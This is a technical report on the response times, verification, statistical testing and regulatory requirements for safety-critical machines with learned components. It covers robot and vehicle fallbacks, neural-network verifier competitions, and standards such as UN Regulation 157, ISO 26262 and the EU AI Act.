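A fallback can be programmed correctly and start on time but still be the wrong action. Cutting the power stops a wheeled robot, but it makes a humanoid fall over, and the humanoid may land on the person the fallback was meant to protect. A humanoid needs an active fallback, such as taking two steps and crouching. Suppose the robot is walking at 1 metre per second, takes 0.45 seconds to detect the danger and switch, and needs another 1.5 seconds to come to rest in a crouch. It travels 1.2 metres in that time, and a person walking towards it at 1.6 metres per second covers 3.12 metres, so the process has to start while they are at least 4.32 metres apart. The robot's balancing software and motors must also keep working throughout, even though a fault in one of them may have triggered the fallback.

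An aircraft can't stop in flight, so its fallback has to keep flying it. Hobbs and colleagues describe an F-16 whose student pilot lost consciousness in a turn over Arizona in May 2016. The aircraft dropped from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than 10 seconds, while the instructor radioed the student to recover. An automatic system then rolled the wings level and pulled up less than 3,000 feet above the ground. At the dive's average rate, the aircraft would have fallen 3,000 feet in little more than three seconds. The case is good evidence that a well-chosen fallback can save a life, although this one guarded against a pilot's incapacity, not a learned controller's mistake.

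A car can stop, but its software may then have to determine whether it should move again. On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped. Its software wrongly classified the crash as a side impact, for which the planned response was to pull over. The car set off again with her underneath and dragged her about 6 metres. Pulling over is a common minimal-risk manoeuvre, but it was harmful here because the software had lost track of her. Once the car had stopped, it no longer had to respond within fractions of a second, so it could have stayed put until a remote operator or someone at the scene had checked that moving was safe.

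Staying put can cause trouble too. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo cars stood still at junctions where the traffic lights had gone dark, and some held up traffic. Waymo said that its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes send a request to remote staff to confirm that they may proceed, and that a surge in these requests delayed the replies. If 100 cars send requests at once and ten staff take 30 seconds over each one, the last car waits five minutes. Dozens of cars waiting for minutes could block an ambulance. A test with a single car would not reveal this delay, because staff would answer its request within 30 seconds.

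## What can be proved or measured before deployment

Before deployment, developers can look for problems such as the backlog of requests from Waymo's cars in two ways. They can prove that a system behaves correctly in every case they describe, or they can run it many times and count the failures. A proof covers only the cases they described, and doing enough runs takes a very long time if failures have to be rare.

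### What a neural-network verifier proves

A neural-network verifier is a program that takes a trained network f, a set X of possible inputs and a set P of acceptable outputs, and tries to prove that

f(x) ∈ P for every x in X.

A formal verifier either proves a statement about the system, finds an input that violates it (a counterexample), or runs out of time. A proof can cover infinitely many inputs, which testing cannot do.

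Suppose a very small network sets the delivery robot's speed s, in metres per second, from the gap g to the nearest person, in metres:

s = max(0, 5(g − 1)) − max(0, 5(g − 1.3)).

Each max(0, …) is a neuron, one of the simple units that make up a network. In this illustrative example, the robot stands still at gaps up to 1 metre and travels at 1.5 metres per second at gaps of 1.3 metres or more. Its developer wants to prove that the commanded speed never exceeds 1.5 metres per second for gaps from 0 to 4 metres.

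A verifier might first work out the range of each neuron separately. The first gives between 0 and 15 and the second between 0 and 13.5, so the speed is at most 15. That bound is correct but far too loose. The verifier then considers gaps below and above 1.3 metres separately. At gaps up to 1.3 metres, the second neuron gives zero and the first gives at most 1.5. At larger gaps both neurons are active, so the speed is 5(g − 1) − 5(g − 1.3) = 1.5. This proves that the speed stays within the limit in both cases.

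Each neuron that could be either active or zero can double the number of cases to check. A network with 300 such neurons could in theory produce 2³⁰⁰ cases, a number with 91 digits. Good tools avoid most of this splitting into cases. But *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) notes that the problem is NP-complete, so no known method avoids this kind of growth in the worst case.

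### How large a network the tools can handle

Developers of neural network verification tools compare them every year at VNN-COMP. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner et al., 2025) reports results for seven tools on 16 main benchmarks and 9 additional ones. Each problem consists of a network, a property to check and a time limit, and the time limits for one benchmark could total at most six hours.

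| Task | Parameters in the network | Time limit per problem |
|---|---|---|
| Classify sentences | about 4,000 | 20 s |
| Advise aircraft how to avoid a collision | about 13,000 | 116 s |
| Recognise objects in small photographs | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 100 s |
| Recognise traffic signs | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 480 s |

The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, settled 2,575 problems on the main benchmarks, proving 1,493 and finding counterexamples for 1,082. This count isn't a success rate, and it depends on which problems the benchmarks include. Up to 1,080 of the problems may have come from the sentence benchmark, whose networks are tiny, while some other benchmarks deliberately leave out problems that simple methods can solve. The competition also scores each tool relative to the best one on each benchmark, so a tool can get a nearly perfect score without solving nearly every problem.

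The largest network in the competition had 138 million parameters, but some of the verification problems set for it allowed only a single pixel to change. The size of the input set matters at least as much as the size of the network, so a supplier who claims to have "verified a network with 100 million parameters" should also have to state which inputs the verification covered.

Verifiers can also be wrong. Three of the seven tools gave incorrect answers or left out a required counterexample, in 62 cases altogether. One tool accounted for 55 of these. It searches for violations by sampling, so its "no violation found" was not a proof. Kaulen and colleagues also found that a counterexample could break a property on one computer but not on another because of tiny rounding differences. A proof obtained on a server may therefore not hold exactly on the robot's chip, particularly if developers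 have switched to less precise arithmetic to save time. The organisers eventually want tools to produce proofs that a separate program can check.

### Why nobody can prove that every pedestrian is detected

Nobody can prove that a detector finds every pedestrian, because the proof would need a definition, in terms of pixels, of the set of all images that contain a pedestrian, and nobody can write one. A formula that correctly decided whether any image belonged to that set would be a perfect pedestrian detector, and the robot could use it instead of the network.

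Developers can state a narrower property, that a detector still finds the pedestrian in one particular photograph if each pixel becomes slightly lighter or darker. A verifier then tries to prove it. VNN-COMP's 2025 object-detection benchmark has this form, and requires at least one of the detector's boxes to still identify the same object under any of the allowed small changes to the image. But the benchmark uses a much smaller network than the original detector, and its images are 52 by 52 pixels, while a high-definition image has more than 700 times as many pixels.

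The proof does not cover the next photograph. If the pedestrian takes half a step, many pixels change by more than the permitted amount, and the new image falls outside the set. Another benchmark checks whether a network still recognises an object when the camera moves, but only for movements of about a hundredth of a millimetre either way, a range the delivery robot crosses in about 13 microseconds.

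A second network that generates images can partly get around this problem. In one benchmark, the generator draws a road scene with a vehicle at a chosen distance, and four other numbers vary the surroundings. The verifier checks that the distance estimated from the image stays close to the chosen one. This property concerns vehicles and distances instead of pixels, so it is much closer to what a safety engineer wants to know. But the proof covers only scenes that the generator can draw, so it doesn't cover overturned lorries if the generator's training images contained none.

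### Analysing the network together with the machine

A neural network controller's commands may each look reasonable and still lead to a crash, because each command changes the conditions for the next. Closed-loop verification therefore analyses the network together with equations for the machine's movement. A verification tool starts with a set of possible positions and speeds, works out every command the network could give, and calculates the set of positions and speeds possible one control cycle later. It repeats this for the required time and checks that the set never includes an unsafe state.

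One test problem in the ARCH-COMP competition involves a car with a learned cruise controller. It is following another car at about 30 metres per second, with a starting gap of 79 to 100 metres, when the car in front suddenly slows down. For the next five seconds, the gap must stay above 10 metres plus the distance the following car travels in 1.4 seconds, or about 52 metres in total at that speed. All four competing tools proved that the gap stays above this limit, each in 3.2 seconds of computing or less.

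Sasaki and colleagues describe 12 such benchmarks, some with several versions. The tool CORA attempted 23 versions. It proved 14 safe, found violations in seven and left two unsettled. One of the 14 proofs covers only a smaller set of starting states. CORA settled most of the versions, but the networks have at most 1,000 neurons and receive exact measurements, such as distance and speed. The proof for the cruise controller would not cover a camera that misjudges the distance to the car in front. The overall results hardly changed from 2025 to 2026.

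Each step makes the calculated set slightly larger than the true one, and these errors accumulate. In a spacecraft-docking problem, simulated flights looked stable, but the calculated set grew so large that CORA could not prove anything. Developers can make verification easier by training a controller with it in mind. For a robot that had to drive around an obstacle, CORA took 412 seconds to verify a controller with standard training and 2.3 seconds for one trained to tolerate uncertain measurements.

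The result of a safety check can depend on assumptions about what lies outside the network. In one aircraft problem, a set of networks issues instructions to a pilot on when to climb or descend to avoid another aircraft. For an initial descent of 22.5 feet per second, CORA proved the encounter safe if the pilot always picks the middle of the permitted accelerations, but found a violation with the same networks if the pilot always picks the worst one.

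### Proofs that include late commands

None of these proofs gives an upper limit on the network's running time. Engineers have to establish that limit separately, for example with response-time analysis, and then make sure the proof assumes the same timing.

The two-neuron network shows what can go wrong. Suppose the person stands still, and the robot updates its speed ten times a second and changes speed instantly. If commands arrive on time, the robot never comes closer than 1 metre to the person. At gaps between 1 and 1.3 metres, the robot halves its distance to the 1-metre line each cycle. At larger gaps, it starts each cycle more than 30 centimetres from that line and moves 15 centimetres.

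Now suppose each command takes effect one cycle late. The robot arrives at full speed, and its gap develops as follows.

| Time | Gap | New command | Speed actually driven |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 ms | 1.30 m | 1.5 m/s | 1.5 m/s |
| 100 ms | 1.15 m | 0.75 m/s | 1.5 m/s |
| 200 ms | 1.00 m | 0 | 0.75 m/s |
| 300 ms | 0.925 m | 0 | 0 |

The robot stops 7.5 centimetres too close, even though the network's command for each gap is unchanged. With a delay of 200 milliseconds, it stops 22.5 centimetres too close.

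To account for the delay, the verifier has to track the pending command as well as the distance between the robot and the person. Xu, Ganguli and colleagues do this for linear machines (those whose next state is a weighted sum of the current state and commands) by adding the previous command to the machine's state. Doing the same for the robot gives a weaker but true result, that if it starts at least 1.3 metres away, it never comes closer than 92.5 centimetres with one cycle of delay. The pending command matters because a robot that starts 1.05 metres away with a command of 1.5 metres per second pending ends up 87.5 centimetres from the person.

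Verification takes more computation when commands are delayed, because each waiting command adds a variable. ARCH-COMP's quadrotor has 12 state variables and three commands, so three cycles of delay would raise the number of variables to 21. Without the delay, the tool CROWN-Reach had to divide the starting states into 1,024 pieces and took almost an hour. Dividing each of three waiting commands into four ranges would produce 64 times as many pieces, and at the same speed the calculation would take more than two and a half days.

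A varying delay is harder still. If every command can be on time or late, 50 cycles allow more than 10¹⁵ patterns. A limit on consecutive missed deadlines helps, because the tool can then group the patterns by how many misses have just occurred. With at most two in a row, it needs three groups. Xu, Ganguli and colleagues represent such limits with a finite automaton, a small state diagram that tracks recent misses. Grouping keeps the calculation manageable but can make the result more cautious. A simpler solution is to hold every command until the end of its cycle, so that one proof with a fixed delay is enough. That proof applies only while the computer always finishes within the cycle.

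A proof for slower control does not always cover faster control. In one ARCH-COMP problem, a network has to bring a pendulum into a permitted range within half a second. Three tools modeled the network as updating its command every 0.05 seconds and proved that it succeeds. The fourth, immrax, can only model a network that responds continuously, and under that assumption the pendulum arrived too late. Frequent updates can also make a proof harder to obtain. Balancing a pole on a cart, another problem, requires about 500 updates in 10 seconds. Only CORA solved it, after shrinking the starting range to 40% of its original width in each of four dimensions, which leaves less than 3% of the original set.

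### How much testing a low failure rate requires

Since proofs can't cover a camera-based detector in the open, developers have to test it, and they need to know how much testing is enough. Suppose each trial fails with probability p and the trials are independent. The chance that all N trials succeed is (1 − p)ᴺ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/N) ≈ 3/N.

If a system's true failure rate were higher than 3/N, it would complete N trials in a row without failing less than 5% of the time. Statisticians therefore call 3/N the 95% upper bound on the failure rate after N trials with no failures.

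| Claim | Failure-free evidence needed | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than one missed deadline in 10,000 frames | 30,000 frames | 50 minutes at 10 frames a second |
| Fewer than one missed deadline in 10 million frames | 30 million frames | about 833 hours at 10 frames a second |
| Fewer than one hazardous failure in 100 million hours | 300 million hours | about 34,000 years for one machine |

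A developer can run a test for 833 hours, or about five weeks without stopping. Allowing for one missed deadline raises the requirement from 30 million frames to about 47 million, or 1,318 hours. But 300 million hours is impractical, because even a fleet of 1,000 robots would have to run continuously for 34 years without a hazardous failure. By the same formula, Uber's 50,000 trips along the route in Tempe could have shown only that this failure occurred in fewer than one trip in about 17,000, even if the trips had been independent.

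Developers can sometimes show that a system meets a demanding target by multiplying two rates. Suppose a person steps into the delivery robot's path once every 10 hours, and a missed deadline causes harm only if it affects the frame that first shows the person. If fewer than one frame in 10 million is late, and lateness does not depend on whether people are nearby, missed deadlines cause harm less than once in 100 million hours. The 833-hour test would then support a claim that would otherwise seem to need 300 million hours of testing.

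Late frames are probably more common around people, because crowds slow perception down. If they are 1,000 times as common when someone steps out, the rate of harm rises to once in 100,000 hours. A developer who wants to multiply how often frames are late by how often people step out has to measure lateness in crowded scenes rather than rely on an average.

### Repeated scenes, new surroundings and software updates

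Late frames tend to cluster, so neighbouring frames don't count as independent trials. Suppose a scene lasts 20 seconds and perception is either on time or late throughout. The 30 million frames then amount to 150,000 trials, and the developer can claim only that fewer than one scene in 50,000 causes delays. To show that fewer than one scene in 10 million does, the test would have to run for about 19 years.

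Replaying the same recording a thousand times provides evidence about variation inside the computer, such as competition for memory, but every replay contains the same pedestrians.

A detector's measured error rate also depends on who appears in the test. The National Academies point out that learned components tend to do well on common cases at the expense of rare ones, so their error rate rises if the rare cases become more frequent. Suppose a detector misses 5% of people in wheelchairs but only 0.01% of everyone else. If wheelchair users make up 1% of the people in the test, the detector misses 0.06% of people overall. If they make up 20% of the people outside a hospital, it misses 1% there, about 17 times as many. An assessor should therefore ask for separate results for each group and setting, even though each result needs its own large sample.

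Software updates weaken the evidence further because the tests were run on the old version. If a company updates its cars every month, a fleet of 1,000 cars running without a break collects about 730,000 hours per version. If no hazardous failure occurs in that time, the company can claim a rate of less than one failure per 243,000 hours. The target of 100 million hours is about 400 times longer. The company could argue that some of the earlier evidence still applies because an update changed only one component. This is reasonable for a small code change if the new code doesn't delay other programs. It is much less convincing after retraining, which can change every weight in a neural network.

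### Guarantees for the worst case, speed for the typical case

A learned component may typically perform very well even though little can be guaranteed about its worst-case behaviour. In *The Safe and Effective Use of Learning-Enabled Components in Safety-Critical Systems*, Agrawal, Baruah and Burns (2020) propose that safety must hold under worst-case behaviour, and that the system should choose, among the safe options, the one that performs best under typical behaviour.

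In their example, a computation has two stages and must collect at least 10 points of value in total. Each stage has several implementations, and some or all of them may be learned. (The letters are added here.)

| Stage | Option | Guaranteed value | Typical value | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | A | 6 | 7 | 30 |
| First | B | 4 | 6 | 10 |
| Second | C | 7 | 8 | 50 |
| Second | D | 4 | 4 | 20 |
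| Second | E | 3 | 6 | 10 |

The fastest plan fixed in advance is A followed by D, which guarantees 10 points in 50 units of time. The system can instead choose the second stage after measuring what the first achieved. If it starts with B and gets the typical 6 points, D guarantees the remaining 4 and the total time is 30. If B delivers only its guaranteed 4 points, the system has to use C and the total time is 60. Starting with A takes 40 in the typical case and 50 in the worst. Agrawal and colleagues would start with B because both choices are safe and B is typically faster.

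The scheme depends on the column of guaranteed values. Agrawal and colleagues admit that finding such lower bounds for learned components demands a lot of the field, but they see no other way to use these components safely. For a pedestrian detector, the highest value that can be guaranteed may be close to zero. If B's guaranteed value were zero, the system could not safely start with B, because no second-stage option guarantees the 10 points it might still need. A learned component is therefore useful under this scheme only when the rest of the system can make up for its worst result in the time left.

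*Functional Uncertainty in Real-Time Safety-Critical Systems* (Baruah, Burns and Griffin, 2022) adds a deadline to the 2020 model and applies it to a vehicle that repeatedly checks whether its path is clear. The vehicle runs several detectors one after another and stops if any of them reports a hazard. If they report a clear path, it keeps running them until their combined uncertainty falls below a target. If that doesn't happen by the deadline, an emergency handler takes over. The table lists the detectors from the paper's example, with the time units read as tens of milliseconds.

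| Detector | Time | Uncertainty at worst | Typical uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 ms | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 2 | 30 ms | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 3 | 40 ms | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1 million |

Suppose the target is one in a billion, the deadline is 90 milliseconds and each detector may run once. Detectors 1 and 2 typically reach the target together after 50 milliseconds, and if they don't, there is still time for detector 3. With a deadline of 70 milliseconds, the vehicle can't run all three. It can safely start with either detector 2 or detector 3, but detector 3 is better because the vehicle then typically needs only detector 1 as well and finishes after 60 milliseconds. If detector 3 does badly, the vehicle runs detector 2 instead of detector 1 and finishes after 70. If it started with detector 2, it would typically need detector 3 as well and take 70. The tighter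 deadline lengthens the typical check from 50 to 60 milliseconds because the vehicle can no longer run detectors 1 and 2 first and still have time for detector 3.

These calculations multiply the uncertainties, which is valid only if the detectors fail independently. If low sun blinds all three in one scene out of 100,000, the combined uncertainty can't be much lower than one in 100,000, which is 10,000 times the target. Baruah and colleagues also assume that each detector estimates its own uncertainty correctly, but neural networks can assign high confidence to wrong answers. A worst-case bound must also hold in all circumstances, whereas a test measures only the average over the circumstances the developer included. To support a bound of one in 1,000 in each of 50 kinds of weather and lighting, the developer would need about 3,000 failure-free independent trials of each kind, or 150,000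 in total.

*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, which Baruah also co-wrote, proposes contracts for the connections between components, moving further away from guarantees about the learned component itself. For example, a contract might state that if images are less than 100 milliseconds old and the camera is clean, the detector reports each person's position within 80 milliseconds, with a stated uncertainty, or answers "unknown". Engineers can then check whether the rest of the system is safe if every contract holds, and monitor the assumptions during operation. The paper is a research agenda, and it acknowledges that writing a contract doesn't make a component fulfil it. Still, a developer can realistically test a contract that includes a time limit and permits "unknown", unlike a promise to detect everyone.

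### Claims an assessor can ask for

If an assessor asks a developer to show that a system is "safe", the answer will be hard to check. The claims in this table are narrower, and someone could find out if any of them were false. The numbers are examples.

| Claim | Evidence | Assumptions | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| The brakes engage within 300 ms of a person appearing in view | Worst-case execution times and response-time analysis for the whole chain | The hardware model is right; no program exceeds its limit | Timing of the whole chain, but not whether the learned component's answer is correct |
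| Perception is late in fewer than one frame in 10 million | 30 million punctual frames | Independent trials; same software and hardware; realistic scenes | Timing of the learned component, but not its answers |
| For every input in a stated set, the network's output stays within limits | A verifier's proof, preferably checked by a second tool | The verifier is correct; the robot's chip computes the same results | The learned component, for that set only |
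| The machine avoids unsafe states for 5 seconds from any stated starting point | Closed-loop verification that includes the longest delay | Accurate measurements; a correct model of the machine | A small learned controller and the machine, but not learned perception |
| The detector misses fewer than one pedestrian in 10,000 in stated conditions | 30,000 different pedestrians with none missed | Independent trials; the test population matches the place of use | The learned component, as a statistical estimate |
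| The fallback can always stop the machine before contact | A proof for the monitor, switching rule and fallback | The monitor's sensors detect the person; brakes and delays match the model | Only the system around the learned component |
| Fewer than one hazardous failure occurs in 100 million hours | An argument that combines several of the claims above, plus data from operation | Failures of different parts are independent, or the argument accounts for shared causes | The whole system, but only as firmly as the weakest claim it relies on |

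## What standards and regulators ask for

An assessor can ask for any of these claims, but a developer has to supply them only if a law or a customer requires it. Laws and UN regulations bind manufacturers wherever governments apply them. Standards from bodies such as ISO and the IEC are voluntary, although authorities often accept compliance with a standard as evidence that a product is legal. Few of these documents specify how quickly a machine must respond. The table is current as of early October 2026.

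| Rule | Status | What it says about time |
|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 157, automated lane keeping | In force since January 2021 | States figures for braking and takeover |
| ISO 26262, faults in road vehicles | Second edition, 2018 | Developer derives a time interval for each hazard |
| ISO 21448, vehicle hazards without a fault | 2022 | No figure; developer sets and justifies acceptance criteria |
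| ISO/PAS 8800, AI in road vehicles | December 2024 | No figure; developer derives requirements for the AI component |
| UN Regulation 185 and Global Technical Regulation 26, automated driving | Voted through in June 2026; Regulation 185 not yet in force | Few figures; developer argues a safety case |
| ISO 10218, industrial robots | 2025 edition | Designer derives distances from stopping times |
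| ISO 25785-1, robots that balance | Draft, planned for 2028 | Not settled |
| IEC 61511, process plants | Second edition, 2016 | Developer derives a response time for each protective function |
| EU Machinery Regulation | Applies from 20 January 2027 | No figure |
| EU AI Act, high-risk duties | Apply from December 2027 and August 2028 | Silent |
| UN Regulation 155, vehicle cybersecurity | In force since January 2021 | No figure for the vehicle's response |

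### Rules with a number in them

UN Regulation 157 covers cars that drive themselves in one lane of a motorway while the driver does something else. It originally allowed speeds up to 60 km/h, and since January 2023 it has allowed up to 130 km/h. When the system reaches its limits, it signals the driver to take over, and it must strengthen the signal within 4 seconds. If the driver doesn't respond, the car starts a minimal-risk manoeuvre, but no sooner than 10 seconds after the first signal unless there is a severe failure. It should then slow down at no more than 4 m/s².

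The 10 seconds give the driver time to look up and understand the road. At 130 km/h, the car travels 361 metres in that time and another 163 metres while braking, so it has to drive safely for more than half a kilometre after the takeover request.

The regulation also covers slower vehicles that cut in. The car must avoid a collision if the other vehicle's sideways movement was visible for at least 0.72 seconds and the time to collision, as that vehicle enters the lane, is longer than

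v_rel/(2 × 6 m/s²) + 0.35 s.

v_rel is the difference in speed, and the time to collision is the gap divided by that difference. The formula for the limit is the stopping-distance formula divided by speed, for a car that brakes at 6 m/s² after a delay of 0.35 seconds. If the other vehicle is 30 km/h slower, the limit is 1.04 seconds, or a gap of 8.7 metres.

Testers can gather the evidence on a test track. A dummy vehicle travelling 30 km/h slower than the automated car cuts in slightly more than 8.7 metres ahead of it, and the car passes if it doesn't touch the dummy. The tester doesn't need to know anything about the software, and another laboratory can repeat the test. A manufacturer with better brakes may also use a slower computer, since a car that brakes at 7 m/s² can take 0.45 seconds to start braking and still pass.

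But ten passes in a row rule out only failure rates above about 26%, and a test on a dry track with one dummy doesn't show how long perception takes in spray and heavy traffic. Regulation 157 therefore also requires the manufacturer to document its safety analysis, and an authority audits it.

EU law also limits how long a driver can look away from the road before the car warns them. According to Centrum.cz's *Nová auta v EU dostala dalšího hlídače*, every new car has needed a distraction warning since 7 July 2026. At 50 km/h or more, the warning must come within 3.5 seconds, with some allowance for measurement and unusual situations. Between 20 and 50 km/h, the basic limit is 6 seconds. The operator in Tempe looked down about 6 seconds before impact, so a 3.5-second limit would have produced a warning with about 2.5 seconds left. That is roughly a second before the last moment when braking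 at Uber's limit could have stopped the car, so an alert person might just have managed to stop in time.

### Standards that leave the calculation to the developer

ISO 26262 requires a car's developer to list the hazards that faults could cause and to set a safety goal for each one. The developer rates each hazard by how badly it could injure someone, how often the car is in a situation where the hazard could cause harm, and how easily a driver could control it. If the car has no driver, the rating for control will usually be the worst possible. For the most demanding goals, random hardware faults should cause a violation less than once in 100 million hours.

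For each goal where timing matters, the developer also specifies the fault-tolerant time interval and shows that the system can detect a fault and react within it. The standard can't set this interval, because a brake fault may become dangerous after a tenth of a second on a motorway but only after several seconds in a car park.

The three road-vehicle standards cover different causes of a late response. ISO 26262 applies if a damaged memory chip slows down perception, while ISO 21448 applies if the hardware works but a crowd gives perception too much to process. ISO 21448 requires developers to find the conditions that trigger such failures, including ones they haven't thought of yet, and to show that the remaining risk meets criteria they have justified.

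ISO/PAS 8800 extends both standards to learned components. It covers the training data, the behaviour of the trained model and the argument that the component is safe enough for its role. A developer might use it to support a claim that the detector recognises partly hidden people within two images. It is a publicly available specification, a provisional document that ISO can publish before experts agree on a full standard.

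ISO 10218 requires the manufacturer of an industrial robot to supply stopping times and distances, which the designer of the robot cell uses to calculate protective distances. Its one well-known fixed limit is a maximum arm speed of 250 millimetres per second when a worker guides the robot by hand control at reduced speed. At that speed, an extra delay of 100 milliseconds adds only 2.5 centimetres of travel, so the speed limit achieves much of what a time limit would.

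Humanoid robots don't fit this standard well because they fall over if a protective stop cuts their power. ISO 25785-1 is meant to cover industrial robots that have to balance actively, on legs or wheels. Until it is published, a manufacturer has to work out its own stopping time and justify it without an agreed method.

The clearest requirement on response time comes from the process industries. IEC 61511 requires the specification for each protective function to state how quickly the function must bring the process to a safe state, within the process safety time. The standard counts damage to the environment as harm, so for the solvent tank described earlier, an engineer would have to specify one response time to protect the worker and another to protect the river.

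Much of the evidence is also easy to check. An engineer can check the tank's 10-minute process safety time by calculating it from flow and volume, and a technician can time the valve during periodic tests. If a valve that used to close in 60 seconds now takes 90, the plant has lost 30 seconds of its margin and has a reason to repair the valve.

Learned components have little place in this scheme. IEC 61508, the general standard on which IEC 61511 builds, advises against using AI to correct faults above the lowest of its four safety levels. That may help explain why no publicly documented spill was caused by a learned component.

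### Laws that mention no time

The EU Machinery Regulation replaces an older directive on 20 January 2027. It requires an emergency stop to halt a dangerous process "as quickly as possible" without creating new risks, but does not specify a time. A manufacturer would normally use technical standards such as ISO 13855 to turn this requirement into specific distances and times.

The regulation is stricter about machine learning. Manufacturers must have an independent body assess any safety function that has "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" based on machine learning. A person detector that stops a robot arm could fall under this rule. It is debatable whether a network counts as self-evolving if its developer trains it once and then freezes its weights. A frozen network is as hard to inspect as one that keeps learning, which is a good safety reason to include it, although its response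 time should be easier to measure.

The EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems were due to start in August 2026. An amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses, including safety components in water, gas and electricity supply, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover. The Act leaves most requirements for cars to vehicle-approval law.

The EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to have an "appropriate" level of accuracy and robustness, which may include backup or fail-safe plans. A person must also be able to oversee the system and interrupt it, for example with a stop button. This oversight has to suit the risk and the context, so an assessor could reasonably ask a developer who relies on a human to show that the human can respond in time, although the Act doesn't explicitly require this.

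UN Regulation 155 requires carmakers to run a cybersecurity management system and to assess threats, including attacks that flood a vehicle with data. They must deal with new threats within a "reasonable timeframe". That timeframe applies to how soon the company fixes a weakness, which could take weeks. It doesn't limit how many milliseconds a car may take to reject a forged brake command. If an altered camera image can make perception take 3 seconds, the carmaker has to identify that threat in its own risk assessment.

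### The new UN rules for automated driving

On 24 June 2026, the UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations adopted the first global rules for vehicles that perform the whole driving task. The same rules take two legal forms. UN Regulation 185 falls under a 1958 agreement, which allows a vehicle approved in one member country to be sold in the others without further checks. Global Technical Regulation 26 falls under a 1998 agreement, which has no such mutual recognition. The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*, an AFP report, says the United States, Canada and China were among the 13 countries that voted for Regulation 26.

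Regulation 185 is not yet in force, and late January 2027 is the earliest realistic date for it to take effect. According to a United Nations treaty notice (2026), the UN received the text on 28 July, and countries then have six months to object. The regulation fails only if more than a fifth of them do. The estimate of about a month in UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), made at the time of the vote, was too early.

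The global technical regulation has no such waiting period, but it doesn't bind manufacturers by itself. According to NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), each country is expected to start a national process for adopting all or part of the regulation, but may decide not to adopt it after giving notice and a reason. A carmaker in the United States therefore doesn't yet have to submit a safety case under these rules.

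Under the new rules, a vehicle must be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. Gardner (2026), in *UN automated driving regulation*, writes that the manufacturer needs a management system that covers safety throughout the vehicle's life, and a safety case supported by simulation, track tests and real driving. The vehicle must also respond appropriately in normal, critical and failure situations, and the manufacturer must keep monitoring it and reporting incidents after approval. Japan's representative, who helped lead the drafting, told the forum that the rules rely more on these duties than on strict pass/fail tests, according to the session record in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced*.

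The rules still include a few specific numbers. An amendment from May 2026, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), lists a deceleration of 4 m/s² in a table on fallback to a "mitigated risk condition", the rules' term for a safe state. At that rate, a car at 50 km/h takes 3.5 seconds to stop. The amendment also sets the image recording interval at 7 seconds before and after an event. In Tempe, that would have covered all the time from when the car first detected the woman to the impact. Another amendment listed by GlobalAutoRegs requires manufacturers to describe how the system responds to failures, for instance by using redundant parts or switching off some of its functions.

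Comparing a vehicle with a human driver can set a lenient standard for reaction time. Guidance in Regulation 157 models a competent driver who takes 0.4 seconds to judge the risk and another 0.75 to start braking. If a pedestrian steps out 20 metres ahead of that driver at 50 km/h, the car hits the pedestrian at more than 40 km/h, whereas a machine that brakes within 0.45 seconds stops in time. A car that reacted only as quickly as the human would meet the benchmark but injure a pedestrian whom a faster-reacting car would not have hit. A regulator might still object, because the regulation also calls for vehicles to prevent foreseeable and preventable injuries, according to the security company AUTOCRYPT's *The UN GTR for ADS*. Regulators need guidance on how to judge which injuries were preventable.

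That guidance was still unfinished in mid-2026. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026) describes a draft on how to interpret the rules and what evidence to provide, with a refined version due in September. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the drafting group has also asked for permission to amend the rules, with final proposals due by January 2029. Delegates haven't settled which road users the rules should cover. An expert from Sentient Futures proposed adding animals to the definition, and others asked whether cars would then have to respond to insects.

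### What a safety case would contain

HORIBA MIRA's *MIRA AV Safety and Security Full Report* (2023), written for the UK transport department, sets out a practical form of safety case report for low-speed automated vehicles. The safety case report would describe the vehicle and its operation, and provide evidence from safety analysis, testing and the company's management system. It would also include an argument for why this evidence is enough to support the claims.

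Suppose the developer of a small shuttle has to show that it responds appropriately when someone steps out from behind a parked van. The shuttle travels at 20 km/h and brakes at 3 m/s², because harder braking might throw standing passengers to the floor. It needs 5.1 metres to stop once the brakes engage. If people can first appear 8 metres ahead, the brakes have to engage within 0.51 seconds. The developer's evidence might look like this. (The figures are illustrative.)

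| Part of the case | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Operation | A survey of the route shows where a person could first appear less than 8 metres ahead; the shuttle goes slower there |
| Analysis | Response-time analysis gives at most 0.4 seconds from a person's appearance to braking |
| Testing | The shuttle stops for dummies of different sizes, in rain, low sun and crowds |
| Management | The company logs the delay on every trip and repeats the tests after each update |
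| Argument | The 0.4 seconds is shorter than the 0.51 available, and the tests include the scenes that slow perception most |

An assessor should spend the most time checking the assumption that a child will appear at least 8 metres ahead. If vans can park so that a child appears only 6 metres ahead, the shuttle has just 0.15 seconds to start braking and can't stop in time. It would have to slow to about 17 km/h there. Even perfect timing evidence wouldn't reveal this mistake, because it is in the description of the street. The assessor also has to check what happens if perception misses the child, since the timing analysis assumes the child is detected.

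### Fixed limits or an argued case

A fixed limit gives everyone the same rule. A small company can learn what it has to achieve without hiring experts to argue its case, and a regulator can withdraw approval if the vehicle fails the test. The public can also see what the government requires.

But the right number depends on the situation. A rule requiring the shuttle to brake within half a second would be strict enough with 8 metres of clear view, too lax with 6, and needlessly strict on an empty square where a person would be visible from 30 metres away. Rule-makers would need separate limits for different speeds, brakes and surroundings, and would still miss some cases. Manufacturers may also concentrate on the tested situation. Regulation 157 can specify a cut-in so exactly because motorways are orderly, with few pedestrians and traffic moving in one direction.

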